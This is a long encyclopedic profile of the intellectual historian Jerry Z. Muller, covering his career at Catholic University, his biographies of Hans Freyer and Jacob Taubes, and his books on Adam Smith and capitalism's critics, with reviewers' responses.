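# Jerry Z. Muller: historian of capitalism and author of The Tyranny of Metrics

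## Who is Jerry Muller, and what has his career been?

Jerry Z. Muller is an American intellectual historian and professor emeritus at the Catholic University of America in Washington, D.C., where he taught from 1984 to 2020. His main subjects are modern German thought, conservatism, and European thinkers' long debate over capitalism. Readers outside history departments mostly know him for *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), a critique of what he calls metric fixation, the belief that standardized numbers can replace judgment and that organizations should publish those numbers and attach rewards and penalties to them.

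Muller is an intellectual historian, which means he studies what thinkers argued in the context of their time, institutions and disputes. An intellectual historian reading Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* asks whom Smith was answering, which laws and trades he saw around him, and how his first readers understood him. Muller also asks what use the old arguments are now, and the title of his *Adam Smith in His Time and Ours* reflects both interests. *Jerry Z. Muller*, a profile page from his former university, the Catholic University of America, places his work on the border between history, social science, philosophy and public policy.

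### Education and teachers

Muller was born in 1954, according to *Jerry Z. Muller Bio*, a short entry on a website about the philosopher Herbert Marcuse. He received his B.A. in history from Brandeis University in June 1977. He spent one of his undergraduate years at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. In *Merchant of Ideas*, an interview for the *Review of Democracy*, he told Vilius Kubekas that he studied modern Jewish thought there with Paul Mendes-Flohr. Muller and Mendes-Flohr stayed in contact afterwards.

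After Brandeis, Muller went to Columbia University, where he earned an M.A. in 1978, an M.Phil. in 1980 and a Ph.D. in May 1984, according to his curriculum vitae (Muller, 2022). That month, Columbia's history department also gave him its Shepard B. Clough prize for a dissertation in European history. A Canadian research council supported him for four of his years at Columbia, and in 1981–82 he held an international research fellowship from the Social Science Research Council in New York. He was a teaching fellow at Harvard in the fall of 1983.

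The vita does not list Muller's dissertation supervisor, but it does show lasting ties to the Columbia historian Fritz Stern, whose book *The Politics of Cultural Despair* traced the ideas of the German right before Hitler. In 1997 Muller co-edited a small volume for Stern's seventieth birthday and contributed an essay reexamining that book. In 2003 he chaired the committee for a dissertation prize in Stern's name. He also wrote memorial notices for the historians George Mosse, David Landes and Walter Laqueur. Mosse and Laqueur both worked on German and Jewish history, the subject of much of Muller's own writing.

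Muller has also acknowledged a debt to the political philosopher Leo Strauss, whom he knew through reading. He told Kubekas that Strauss's essay "Persecution and the Art of Writing" mattered to him for its method. Strauss argued that authors who fear punishment put their real views between the lines, for careful readers to find. This was a practical tool for a young historian about to read German professors who published under the Nazis, since the printed text alone could not establish what they believed.

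### Thirty-six years at Catholic University

Muller joined the history department of the Catholic University of America as an assistant professor in the fall of 1984, a few months after finishing at Columbia, and never moved to another university. He became associate professor in 1990 and "ordinary professor", the university's term for full professor, in 1996. He chaired the department from 2009 to 2015 and became professor emeritus in June 2020. Some author notes have the chairmanship wrong. Rorotoko's *Jerry Z. Muller*, for instance, calls him chair while also listing *The Tyranny of Metrics*, which he wrote after his term as chair and published three years after it ended.

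Grants and visiting posts gave Muller time away from teaching. The American Council of Learned Societies supported him in 1985–86, the Olin Foundation in 1987–88 and again in 1999, and the Bradley Foundation in 1990–91. Olin and Bradley were two of the main American funders of conservative scholarship. He was a visiting scholar at the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs in 1993–94 and spent July 2001 at the Rockefeller Foundation's study center in Bellagio, Italy. In the spring of 2006 he was a fellow of the American Academy in Berlin, where he did some of the research for a biography of the philosopher of religion Jacob Taubes. Catholic University gave him its Distinguished Research Award in 2017.

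His teaching and writing covered related subjects. One graduate course traced the links between religion, the critique of religion and political thought, from Thomas Hobbes and Baruch Spinoza in the seventeenth century to Matthew Arnold and Friedrich Nietzsche in the late nineteenth. By his own account, this course led him to return to Strauss and helped lay the groundwork for the Taubes book. He reached a larger audience in 2009 with "Thinking about Capitalism", a series of 36 recorded lectures for the Teaching Company, which sells university-style courses to the general public. He also taught short seminars elsewhere, including one in New Haven in 2015 with the economic historian Harold James on the institutional, moral and social sides of the economy.

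On May 7, 2021, the year after he retired, the department held an afternoon of talks in his honor over Zoom. The program that the Catholic University of America published is a fair guide to how colleagues divide up his work. Jeffrey Herf, a historian of modern Germany, spoke on Nazism and the intellectuals, the political theorist Samuel Goldman on Muller as a historian of conservatism, and Ryan Hanley of Boston College on the intellectual history of capitalism. Peter Dougherty of Princeton University Press looked back on three decades of thinking about capitalism with him. None of the four talks had metrics in its title. Fellow scholars seem not to have seen The Tyranny of Metrics, the book that made him widely known, as a separate field of his work, or at least not one that needed its own speaker.

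Two further panels dealt with Muller as a student, teacher and colleague. The speakers included Stephen Whitfield of Brandeis, Steven Aschheim of the Hebrew University, and three graduates of Muller's university, who earned their degrees between 1988 and 2019. One had gone on to work at the State Department and another at the Washington office of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Muller closed the day with a talk on his "intellectual journey" in teaching and writing.

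### The books

Muller has written six books and edited or co-edited two more:

- 1987: *The Other God That Failed* (Princeton), on Hans Freyer, a German sociologist who put his hopes in National Socialism and later came to accept liberal democracy.
- 1993: *Adam Smith in His Time and Ours* (Free Press), on Smith as a designer of institutions for a decent society.
- 1997: *Conservatism* (Princeton), an anthology of conservative social and political thought from David Hume onward, with Muller as editor.
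- 1997: *Fritz Stern at Seventy* (German Historical Institute), the birthday volume, with Marion Deshmukh as co-editor.
- 2002: *The Mind and the Market* (Knopf), on what modern European thinkers made of capitalism.
- 2010: *Capitalism and the Jews* (Princeton), on Jews in commercial society and what others thought of them there.
- 2018: *The Tyranny of Metrics* (Princeton), on the misuse of performance measurement.
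- 2022: *Professor of Apocalypse* (Princeton), the life of Jacob Taubes.

Muller's books are separated by long gaps, such as the nine years between the Smith book and *The Mind and the Market*, but his work on several of their subjects overlapped. He published on Freyer's radical conservatism in 1991 and again in 1994, well after the Freyer book and on either side of the Smith book. He was interviewing people about Taubes from 2004, long before he wrote about metrics.

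By the fall of 2022, *The Mind and the Market* had been translated into Korean, Chinese, Farsi, Japanese and Hebrew. *The Tyranny of Metrics*, published sixteen years later, had already been translated into nine languages, with a Spanish edition on the way. The invitations that followed it came largely from people who run or fund organizations. Muller spoke on metrics at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York, at the annual conference of the Arnold Foundation in Houston and at a treasury department's governance conference in Oslo. In November 2020, *Medical Teacher*, a journal for people who train doctors, published his article "The Perils of Metric Fixation".

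### The essayist

Besides his books, Muller wrote from early on for magazines aimed at educated general readers. He published three long pieces in the monthly *Commentary* in 1988 and 1989. One of them, "Capitalism: The Wave of the Future", appeared in December 1988, eleven months before the Berlin Wall fell. The magazine *Dialogue* reprinted it in twelve languages, and the Voice of America broadcast extracts. Through the 1990s he wrote regularly for *The Public Interest*, the policy quarterly co-founded by Irving Kristol, and reviewed books for the *Times Literary Supplement* and the *Wall Street Journal*, often on Smith or Edmund Burke. He later wrote *The democratic threat to capitalism* (Muller, 2007) for a *Daedalus* issue on capitalism and democracy, and a series of short columns for Project Syndicate, which distributes commentary to newspapers around the world.

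Muller's most widely circulated essays appeared in *Foreign Affairs*. "Us and Them" (2008), on the enduring power of ethnic nationalism, drew enough disagreement that the magazine printed his reply to critics four months later. Three anthologies on politics and international relations have since reprinted it in whole or in part, most recently in 2019. Readers who came to Muller through *The Tyranny of Metrics* may not know this essay, which has little to do with markets or management. He later published "Capitalism and Inequality: What the Right and the Left Get Wrong" (2013) and "The Neosocialist Delusion" (2020) in the magazine.

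In March 2006 *Perspectives*, the magazine of the American Historical Association, published Muller's essay on how academics should write, "Style Is Not a Luxury Option: Reflections on the Prose of the Profs". As its title suggests, the essay treats good prose as a necessary part of a scholar's work. Muller had by then followed this principle for some time, publishing *The Mind and the Market* with Knopf, a commercial house, and writing for newspapers as readily as for journals of German history.

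This way of writing has won him readers among economists. Econlib (2010), an economics website, called him an outstanding intellectual historian, and Tabarrok (2024), in *Muller on Capitalism*, named him a personal favorite in the field. Both described *The Mind and the Market* as a classic. Econlib and Tabarrok's blog, Marginal Revolution, are friendly to free markets, so their praise is better evidence of where Muller has found an audience than of what economists in general think of him.

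### Since 2022

Muller has continued to publish since retiring. In September 2022, four months after the Taubes biography, he published an article on liberalism and religious freedom in the *Journal of Religion, Culture, and Democracy*. His vita from that fall also listed two forthcoming chapters, one on nationalism and capitalism for a Cambridge history of nationhood and one for a volume on the sociologist Peter Berger.

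In the spring of 2024 the *Journal of Applied Corporate Finance*, which had run an excerpt from the Smith book in 2009, published five of his essays as a *Special Collection of Essays by Jerry Z. Muller*. They cover the moral benefits of markets, inequality, nationalism, the pressure that democracy puts on capitalism, and the Jews. The journal's audience of finance professors and company treasurers is unusual for an intellectual historian but typical of his readership.

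Since 2025 he has written mainly on the newsletter platform Substack. Reletter's directory page *Jerry Z. Muller* listed 19 issues by mid-2026, on subjects including *The Wealth of Nations*, Alexis de Tocqueville's *Democracy in America* and Zionism. That spring he began writing there about artificial intelligence. He posted "Thinking Like Adam Smith about AI" on April 28, after a conference on AI and contemporary capitalism at Wake Forest University, followed by "What Is Happening in AI?". In a third post, "Steal My Book?", he started from the $1.5 billion that the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a class action lawsuit, and tried to distinguish good from bad theft of intellectual property.

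The newsletter's first purpose, though, was to try out a book. Muller had lectured on "planned grandparenthood" as early as June 2019, and in 2022 he listed a work in progress with that title, which has since been replaced by a gentler one. In the series' opening post, *Passing It On*, he published a draft introduction, invited comments, and promised qualifications and nuance in later installments. He gave no date for the finished book.

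The draft begins by claiming that grandchildren are among the deepest pleasures of life and that educated people hardly talk about them. If two generations each have a first child at thirty, the grandparent is sixty when the first grandchild is born. If both wait until thirty-eight, the grandparent is seventy-six, with less strength and fewer years to enjoy the grandchild. Anyone who wants to be a younger grandparent has to think about it in their twenties, when long education, the wish to be "established" first and the idea of one's twenties as a time for experiment all encourage delay. Muller considers women's access to advanced education a real moral gain and does not propose to undo it. He objects to the ideal of self-realization, which he traces in part to the psychologist Abraham Maslow, and to the habit of resting one's whole identity on a career that economic change may end.

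He expects the objection that nobody can plan such things, since marriage depends on luck and timing. He answers that people plan careers under the same uncertainty because planning improves the odds. The comparison is reasonable but limited, since a career plan doesn't require a spouse, and a plan for grandchildren also depends on what one's children decide decades later. He concedes that marriage and children are not best for everyone and promises to write about aunts, uncles and mentors as "second best solutions". One of the first readers to comment objected instead to the emphasis on biological descent, and told him about an adopted son and a stepdaughter whom the family loved no less.

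## What do his lives of Hans Freyer and Jacob Taubes show about intellectuals and radical politics?

Muller has written biographies of two intellectuals who backed radical movements and later drew away from them. Hans Freyer, the subject of *The Other God That Failed*, was a sociologist who supported the Nazis. Jacob Taubes, the subject of *Professor of Apocalypse*, was a philosopher and ordained rabbi who championed the student left in West Berlin. Despite their opposing politics, both men had contempt for liberal, commercial society. Muller treats the ideas behind that contempt as ones that able people could find convincing.

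Muller told Kubekas that the first book came in part from what he considers one of the great questions of the twentieth century, how highly intelligent people could have found National Socialism attractive. Freyer was a careful man and a leading figure in his discipline, so madness does not explain his attraction to it. In *Longing for Reconciliation*, the philosopher Susan Neiman (2023) recalls an Oxbridge philosopher who did give that explanation, telling her that German intellectuals who accepted fascism were simply mad and no more puzzling than a man who thinks he is a teapot.

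### Freyer and the "other god"

The title of the Freyer book plays on *The God That Failed*, a 1949 volume of confessions edited by the British Labour politician Richard Crossman. Its contributors were Louis Fischer, André Gide, Arthur Koestler, Ignazio Silone, Stephen Spender and Richard Wright. According to The New York Sun, they asked why they had ardently supported the Soviet Union and the communist movements that served it, and why they became disillusioned. Muller's "other god" is fascism, above all National Socialism. His title implies that the radical right also had believers who lost their faith in much the same way.

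Freyer complained that liberal society gave people nothing to serve. In *What Is Conservative Social and Political Thought?*, the introduction to his anthology *Conservatism*, Muller (1997) says that Freyer and the jurist Carl Schmitt attacked the "economization of existence". Muller means by this that earning, spending and family life had crowded out any heroic or transcendent goal for which individuals might subordinate themselves to a collective purpose. He holds that both men deliberately used their gifts as writers to help weaken support for liberal democracy in Germany, and that their writing had this effect.

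In the early 1930s Freyer turned the complaint into a political program in a short book, *Revolution von rechts* ("Revolution from the Right"). He argued that industrial society had absorbed the workers' movement by granting it social reforms, so no revolution would now come from the left. The Volk, the people as a national whole, would make the next revolution, he argued, and would free the state from the economic interests that had captured it. The book never mentions Hitler or his party, and Muller takes some trouble to explain why.

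Freyer never joined the Nazi Party, but in 1933 he praised Hitler in a speech applauding Germany's withdrawal from the League of Nations, which he saw as a first step toward undoing the Versailles settlement. He later lost confidence in the regime, and by the late 1930s he was publishing disguised criticism of it. From 1938 to 1944 he was a visiting professor in Budapest. After the war he accepted liberal democracy, without enthusiasm, as the best arrangement available.

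Muller describes how radical conservatives gave up their hopes of total change and came to accept liberal democracy, a process he calls deradicalization. Freyer changed his politics more than his philosophy. According to Muller, Freyer kept his old objection to the Enlightenment, that reason does not prescribe the same institutions for every people in every age.

### Two kinds of conservative

Muller gave his clearest account of what Freyer had believed, and of how it differs from ordinary conservatism, ten years later in the anthology. He writes that ordinary conservatism rests on what he calls "historical utilitarianism". If an institution has survived for a long time, it has probably met some human need, even one that nobody can name, so anyone who wants to abolish it has to make the case. In the 1770s the German writer Justus Möser defended the social penalties on illegitimate children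 in this way. He granted that the penalties were a burden but argued that lifting them would reduce the incentive to marry, and so weaken marriage, on which much else depended. Conservatives of this kind expect reforms to have harmful unintended consequences, because they think society is too complex for anyone to understand fully.

Radical conservatives agree with other conservatives that people need strong institutions, but they think the existing ones are too decayed to conserve and that a strong state must create a new order by force. The publicist Arthur Moeller van den Bruck said that being conservative meant "creating things that are worth conserving". Radical conservatives therefore abandon most of the old conservative cautions. They no longer count an institution's long survival in its favor, and they replace modesty about what anyone can know with a cult of will. They also turn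 to a mythical past because they find their actual inheritance unworthy. In place of the inherited culture that ordinary conservatives value as a "second nature", they put physical nature, in the form of blood and soil.

Muller does not think the line between conservatism and radicalism is secure. Conservatives sometimes face a situation in which only radical action seems able to save the institutions they value, and he says no general rule can settle what they should do then. This partly answers his question about why intelligent people turn to radical politics. Conservatives ordinarily respect authority and worry about its decay. They can reach a radical position by concluding that the decay has gone too far, which is a judgment about society that intelligent people can get wrong.

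Reviewers liked the anthology. *Right Thinking*, a review in First Things, called the introduction excellent and singled out its treatment of the conservative distrust of abstract theory. In *Conservatism*, the political scientist Charles Kesler recommended the collection to both supporters and opponents of American conservatism, which he thought was beginning to look frazzled.

### Objections to the Freyer book

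*The Other God That Failed* divided its reviewers partly along political lines. The Los Angeles Times critic, in *Modernity and Other Failed Gods*, was persuaded that hostility to liberal democracy could feed radical politics on either side, and noted that Herbert Marcuse, later a hero of the 1960s left, had greatly admired Freyer's work. A reviewer for Chronicles, a magazine of the traditionalist American right, thought Muller had read into German history the story of American neoconservatives, many of them former leftists who had come to accept liberal democracy. The reviewer also found the parallel with communism inexact. Muller had chosen Freyer as the radical right's counterpart to the Marxist philosopher György Lukács on the left, but Lukács stayed loyal to his party until he died, while Freyer never belonged to one.

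The point about membership is weaker than it looks, because Crossman had divided his own contributors into party initiates and sympathizers who worshipped from a distance, and Freyer would fit the second group. The Chronicles reviewer also called Muller's account of Freyer's conduct honest, so the disagreement is mostly about how harshly to judge a man who welcomed Hitler's foreign policy in 1933 and soon changed his mind. The reviewer has a stronger case on the comparison with neoconservatives, since Muller wrote for their magazines and knew some of them, but the resemblance between the two stories does not make either of them false.

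The historian Geoff Eley made a briefer criticism in 2010. In a footnote to *Origins, Post-Conservatism, and the History of the Right*, a review of two other books for *Central European History*, he cited page 38 of *The Other God That Failed* as an example of "a similar determinism". In neighboring notes he discusses the sociologist Stefan Breuer, who holds that industrial society, as it develops, makes people dissatisfied with it and long for a lost wholeness. Eley seems to object that Muller also attributes too much to modernization and too little to events and choices.

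The charge is partly right about the discontent itself, since Muller does describe radical conservatism as a recurrent response to markets, parliaments and competing values, well beyond interwar Germany. But it does not fit his account of what people did with their discontent. Lukács shared much of Freyer's distaste for bourgeois life and became a communist. Freyer changed his mind within a few years, while German society stayed just as modern as before. If modernization fixed people's politics, the deradicalization that makes up half of Muller's story could not have happened. Muller attributes the difference between conservatives and radical conservatives to belief, temperament and experience, and sometimes to circumstance alone. A better objection might be that one professor's life, however representative, cannot show how much each of these mattered for others.

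### How the Taubes biography came about

Muller's second biography, of Taubes, began with a chance conversation in about 2003. Muller had recently published *The Mind and the Market* and went to hear the political theorist Thomas Pangle lecture on Leo Strauss. Irving Kristol and his wife, the historian Gertrude Himmelfarb, both of whom Muller knew, were in the audience. He remembered reading that Taubes had taught them in a seminar on the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides just after the Second World War, and he asked whether they recalled him. Kristol said that Taubes was the only really charismatic intellectual he had ever known and that somebody should write about him, and Himmelfarb suggested that Muller might do it.

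Muller had met Taubes once, in Jerusalem in 1980. When he looked into Taubes's life, he found that Taubes had dealt with many people Muller had already written about, among them Lukács, Marcuse, Schmitt and Jürgen Habermas. He concluded that few others knew enough about these separate circles to follow Taubes through all of them.

Taubes was hard to write about because he had published little. Born in Vienna in 1923, he grew up partly in Zurich, where his father was a rabbi, and finished his only real book, *Occidental Eschatology*, as a doctoral dissertation at twenty-three. He then taught in New York, Jerusalem and Berlin. Muller told Kubekas that Taubes's influence came less from his writings than from his presence and conversation, and that he wrote mostly letters to friends, colleagues and enemies. Muller therefore had to rely on letters and people's memories, where most intellectual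 historians rely on published texts. Taubes had died in 1987 and his contemporaries were growing old, so Muller did much of the interviewing between 2004 and 2006, in Israel, Germany, France and the United States. He finished the book many years later, after writing *The Tyranny of Metrics* in between.

Muller eventually interviewed more than a hundred people, according to McCole (2024), in *Professor of Apocalypse*, a review for *Central European History*. Memories of a man like Taubes need careful handling. In one famous story, suspicious colleagues invent a medieval philosopher who supposedly stood between Thomas Aquinas and Duns Scotus, and Taubes holds forth on the philosopher's views. Neiman points out that Muller records four different groups of colleagues as the story's source. She adds that only a very gifted man could improvise an answer at all.

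Taubes's children, Ethan and Tania, first checked Muller's reliability with his old teacher Paul Mendes-Flohr, who had known their father in Berlin. They suggested people to interview and later shared letters from the late 1940s and early 1950s. They also talked to him about their father's bipolar disorder, which Tania, a psychiatrist, could discuss with some authority. Muller sent them early drafts of each chapter for criticism, and he dedicated the book to them. This closeness to the family does not seem to have softened the biography. Even admiring reviewers saw in it a portrait of a man who deceived and hurt people.

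### The go-between and the rule-breaker

Muller sees Taubes first as a go-between who carried ideas between disciplines, countries and political camps. Gordon (2022) recounts an example involving all three in *Professor of Apocalypse*, a review for the *Journal of Libertarian Studies*. On a visit to Chicago, Taubes met the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek and noted his interest in the philosophy of science. Some two decades later, hoping to bring the philosopher Paul Feyerabend to Berlin, Taubes wrote to Hayek for an opinion. Hayek praised Feyerabend warmly and sent a set of his articles. Hayek called intellectuals "secondhand dealers in ideas", and Gordon thinks any verdict on Taubes depends on whether he was more than that.

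Muller also calls Taubes an antinomian, a person who defies established law and norms. The term comes from theology, as did Taubes's antinomianism. His *Occidental Eschatology* traces a line of movements, first Jewish and Christian and later secular, that condemned the existing world and expected its end. Each failed, but the discontent survived underground until another movement arose, and Taubes counted Marxism among the heirs. His lifelong model was the Apostle Paul, whom he read as a rebel against Roman authority as well as Jewish law. Muller considers that reading one-sided, though it later appealed to radical philosophers such as Giorgio Agamben and Alain Badiou. Taubes also defied norms in his private life, and his many affairs harmed both his marriages.

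His dealings with Carl Schmitt show both sides of him. Schmitt was an antisemite and a prominent legal theorist of the Nazi state who refused to repudiate the regime after the war. In *Political Theology* (1922), he had argued that modern political concepts are religious concepts in secular form. He compared a sovereign who suspends the law in an emergency to a God who suspends the laws of nature in a miracle. Muller finds the analogy vague, but Gordon thinks it was precise and traces it to the medieval distinction between God's absolute power and the ordinary course of nature.

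Taubes, who had long looked for religion inside politics, found this irresistible, and he taught Schmitt to left-wing students in Berlin. He also visited Schmitt, and they discussed the theologian Erik Peterson's 1935 attack on *Political Theology*. Taubes took him through Paul's Epistle to the Romans to show him that Paul did not regard the Jews as the enemy. Both men were fascinated by the moment of emergency, when everything might change. Schmitt cast himself as the *katechon*, the biblical figure who holds back chaos, while Taubes took the opposite role and would let the old order fall.

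Muller thinks Taubes was drawn to Schmitt's learning, his scorn for rule-bound bourgeois life, and the puzzle of why a brilliant man had served the Nazis. The same puzzle had prompted Muller's first book. Neiman, who knew Taubes in Berlin in the 1980s, thinks Schmitt was saying aloud what most West Germans privately felt, and that Taubes needed to understand how the German culture he loved had made him its mortal enemy. In her view, Taubes also hoped for a reconciliation between Germans and Jews, and believed that redemption, if it meant anything, had to be open even to someone like Schmitt. Her account better explains why a rabbi would want to argue with Schmitt about Paul's Letter to the Romans, while Muller's better explains why Taubes would assign Schmitt's work to Marxists.

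### Division 11

Taubes taught at the Free University of Berlin from 1961, at first alternating between it and Columbia, and settled there in 1966. According to Muller, he was the radical students' most enthusiastic supporter on the faculty from the end of that year. In 1970 the university created Division 11, which joined philosophy to the social sciences, and Taubes became its first dean. The division was meant to overcome the narrow specialization that Marxists saw as a fault of bourgeois scholarship. Taubes brought in Marcuse to speak, and the division tried to get Angela Davis, who was then under indictment in the United States.

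Muller told Kubekas that Marxism soon became the only common ground among the disciplines, and that it hardened into Leninism. Students disrupted classes and gained influence over the appointment of professors. Many of the best scholars left, including some Taubes had recruited, and others he wanted, such as Habermas, would not come. Between about 1972 and 1975, Taubes turned against what he had helped to build. A Berlin journalist put him in touch with Peter Glotz, the city's minister of education. Working with Glotz, Taubes helped dissolve the division and re-establish philosophy with outside scholars. Muller tells the episode partly to show how intellectual influence works through introductions and appointments that histories of ideas usually leave out.

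McCole calls this change of heart a "painful political and personal process of deradicalization", using the word from the subtitle of the Freyer book. In both cases, experience of a movement in power changed the man's mind when argument had not. But Freyer came to accept liberal democracy, whereas Taubes remained on the left and spent his last months lecturing on Paul as an enemy of the Roman order. Taubes had defended a university, or at least the quality of its philosophers, but he kept his taste for upheaval.

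Neiman disputes Muller's picture of these years. By her account, Taubes and his second wife, the philosopher Margherita von Brentano, spent much of the period trying to restrain students who rejected every old book, while right-wing politicians used the students' demands as an excuse to block all left-wing appointments. The students were angry because they had learned that their parents and teachers were complicit in Nazi crimes. She says Muller misses this because he regards fascism and communism as variants of one disorder, and that he wrongly portrays Brentano as a Stalinist. Neiman was close to the couple, which makes her well informed but also partisan. Still, the title of Muller's first book pairs the two movements as failed gods, and someone who starts from that pairing may well pay more attention to what the Berlin radicals were becoming than to what had enraged them. The strongest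 evidence for Muller's view of what happened to Division 11 is that Taubes helped to close it even though he had every reason to defend it.

### Scandal and the reviewers

Most of the scholarly reviews were favorable. McCole calls *Professor of Apocalypse* the definitive biography, and Stephen Di Trolio Coakley, writing in JCRelations, praises it for telling a compelling story without hagiography. Neiman, the main dissenter, finds a heap of stories with no guiding thread. She thinks that Muller, in repeatedly asking why Taubes wrote so little, ignores how many philosophers after Auschwitz doubted that philosophy was still possible. She also accuses him of slighting the women in Taubes's story, noting that he gives the men Taubes met in Berlin full names and summaries of their work but calls Brentano "Margherita".

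Muller told Kubekas that he and Taubes's children were sometimes troubled by reviews that dwelt on the sensational material, such as the love affairs and the unacknowledged borrowing from other scholars. Gordon, however, mentions the affairs briefly, declines to go into detail, and writes mostly about Maimonides, Marx and Schmitt. The scandal is also prominent in the book itself. McCole observes that Taubes's relations with women are a central theme of the biography, and Neiman says a reader who hoped to understand the man finishes it feeling faintly like a peeping Tom. Muller had decided that Taubes influenced people mainly through his personality, so he could hardly play down the worst of it.

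## What does he argue about capitalism and its critics?

Freyer and Taubes both despised commercial society. Muller's books on capitalism cover a wider range of thinkers, including some who admired it and others who disliked it but wanted to understand it. He uses "capitalism" to mean a system of private property and free exchange in which most people buy most of what they consume and pay for it by selling most of what they produce. In the essays reprinted in 2024, Muller says its elements came together only in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, in parts of Europe and North America. Adam Smith was among the first to ask how it would affect the people living under it.

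### Adam Smith and the decent society

Muller's *Adam Smith in His Time and Ours* treats Smith's economics as part of a moral project. Smith, a moral philosopher by profession, was born in 1723 in a poor and mostly rural Scotland. He wanted "universal opulence", which Michael Novak, in *A Smith for All Seasons*, a review for First Things, explains as steadily rising real wages and falling costs for basic goods. Smith thought that imagination lets people put themselves in another's place and judge their own conduct, while sympathy lets them share what others feel. With practice, a person learns to see himself as an "impartial spectator" would. Smith also thought reason too weak to resist passion and custom alone, so he looked for institutions that would make self-control easier. Muller calls this approach "psychological institutionalism".

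The market is one such institution. In *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith says that we get our dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker by appealing to their interest, not their benevolence. Muller draws attention to the next step in the passage, which readers usually take as a defense of self-interest. There Smith says that only a beggar chooses to live mainly on other people's kindness. A customer who pays the butcher owes him no obedience afterwards, whereas a serf or a slave is subject to a master's will. The butcher has to think about what the customer wants. If he wants the customer to come back, he also has a reason not to cheat, which a trader making a single sale may lack. The customer gains some independence and the butcher a habit of honesty, although neither intended this.

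The benefit depends on the rules, however, because butchers who collude to raise prices are also following their interest. According to the publisher's description on The Great Thinkers' *Adam Smith in His Time and Ours by Jerry Muller*, Muller reads *The Wealth of Nations* partly as a warning about the threat that organized merchants pose to the common good.

Muller devotes one chapter to social science as "the anticipation of the unanticipated". Smith's account of the division of labor shows why a legislator would want such a science. An employer who splits a job into simple steps only wants more output, but Smith warned that a worker who spends his life on one or two of those steps loses the habit of using his mind. Smith's remedy was cheap, publicly supported local schooling. Another chapter, "The Visible Hand of the State", covers the duties of government, a side of Smith that Novak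 says his own teachers had neglected.

The reviewer for the Acton Institute, which promotes free markets on religious grounds, expected libertarians to be suspicious of both "designing" and "decent" in the book's subtitle. The reviewer described Smith, as Muller presents him, as a "piecemeal social engineer", the philosopher Karl Popper's phrase for someone who reforms institutions bit by bit. The reviewer still recommended the book above any other introduction to Smith.

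The word "designing" needs some defense, since Smith himself mocked the "man of system" who thinks he can arrange people like pieces on a chessboard. Muller's reading can be defended because the Smith he describes changes the rules under which people pursue their own aims, but lets them choose those aims. However, anyone who changes the rules has to predict how people will respond, and a theory of unintended consequences is a reason to doubt such predictions.

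### The long argument over the market

In *The Mind and the Market*, Muller examines what European thinkers said the market does to morals, culture, community and the state. He includes philosophers, poets and social scientists as well as economists, and sets each in his own time and place. The book opens with two old traditions that distrusted moneymaking. John Lunn, in a blog post titled *On Jerry Muller's THE MIND AND THE MARKET* (2012), identifies them as Christianity and civic republicanism, the ideal of the citizen devoted to the common good. The book shared the Historical Society's 2004 Donald Kagan Prize for the best book in European history published in 2002 or 2003.

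Voltaire was an early defender of the market. In his *Philosophical Letters* he described the London stock exchange, where Jews, Muslims and Christians dealt with one another as if they shared a religion and used the word "infidel" only for bankrupts. As Muller explains it, people who are all trying to make money have less reason to fight about salvation.

Justus Möser, an official in the small German territory of Osnabrück, feared much the same effect. He complained that peddlers gave peasant households new wants by bringing them ribbons and other novelties. Imported goods also took business from local guild craftsmen, whose trades carried rank and duties as well as an income. Möser expected trade to wear away the differences between places. Voltaire was glad to see people care less about inherited differences, but Möser thought they were most of what made a community worth belonging to.

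G. W. F. Hegel partly agreed with both positions. Earning a living, he thought, gives people a sense of independence, and doing it for a family turns self-interest into concern for something shared. Because people can earn only by supplying what others want, they have to take an interest in other people. But in the 1820s Hegel noticed that if a man's self-respect depends on his job, unemployment damages his self-respect as well as his income. Markets keep changing what people want, so they keep making specialized skills useless. Hegel therefore wanted occupational associations and a strong state around the market.

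Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist, called this process "creative destruction". Karl Marx had attributed it to the drive to accumulate capital, but Schumpeter credited entrepreneurs who introduce new goods and methods. He admired capitalism but doubted that it would last, partly because it educates and supports the intellectuals who attack it.

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek defended the market as a way of using knowledge that no single person has. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users use less of it without knowing why it is scarce. Hayek called this kind of order "spontaneous" and distrusted planners who hoped to improve on it. Muller shares Hayek's respect for dispersed knowledge but is closer to Adam Smith in stressing the need for deliberately designed institutions. In 2007 he published a chapter called "The Limits of Spontaneous Order: Skeptical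 Observations on an Hayekian Theme".

Muller concludes that capitalism's defenders and critics often agree about what the market does but disagree about whether that is good. Even Freyer agreed with liberals that international trade weakens national differences, and he objected to trade for that reason. Muller himself lists moral benefits of the market and gives each a "dark side". Self-reliance can turn into contempt for dependence, and attention to customers can turn into constantly selling oneself. He also takes from the sociologist Georg Simmel the idea that modern associations resemble the limited-liability company, since each involves only a small part of a person's life. Someone can therefore be a Buddhist, a molecular biologist and a jazz lover at once, but may end up with no binding commitment to anything.

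Muller complains that philosophers who judge capitalism rarely ask "compared to what?" He says they measure it against a utopia, or against a past they imagine from the lord's point of view rather than the serf's. This is a good reply to anyone nostalgic for feudalism, but it is less useful against a critic who wants a different kind of capitalism, such as one with stronger unions or higher taxes.

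A Foreign Affairs reviewer, quoted in Mises Wire's *Capitalism and Its Critics*, valued the book more for bringing so many thinkers together than for what it adds on any one of them. The reviewer concluded from it that the anti-globalization movement's complaints are old and come from how capitalism works, not from recent policies. If so, no single reform will end them, a view Muller takes in his later essays on policy.

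### Capitalism and the Jews

Muller noticed that intellectuals' views of capitalism were often linked to their views of Jews. *Capitalism and the Jews* collects four essays he wrote on this connection over about two decades.

The first, "The Long Shadow of Usury", begins with the medieval Church, which condemned lending at interest but allowed Jews to do it because the economy needed credit. Bernard of Clairvaux, a twelfth-century abbot, referred to such lending with a verb that meant acting like a Jew. The Church's condemnation rested on the assumption that only physical labor makes gain legitimate. People who held this view overlooked the useful work lenders do in judging risks and gathering knowledge. Muller finds the same assumption in Marx's claim that labor is the only source of value. In a passage that Econlib quotes, Muller says that John Maynard Keynes objected instead to deferred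 gratification, which Keynes called "purposiveness". In 1930 Keynes linked this trait to the Jews and their supposed love of compound interest.

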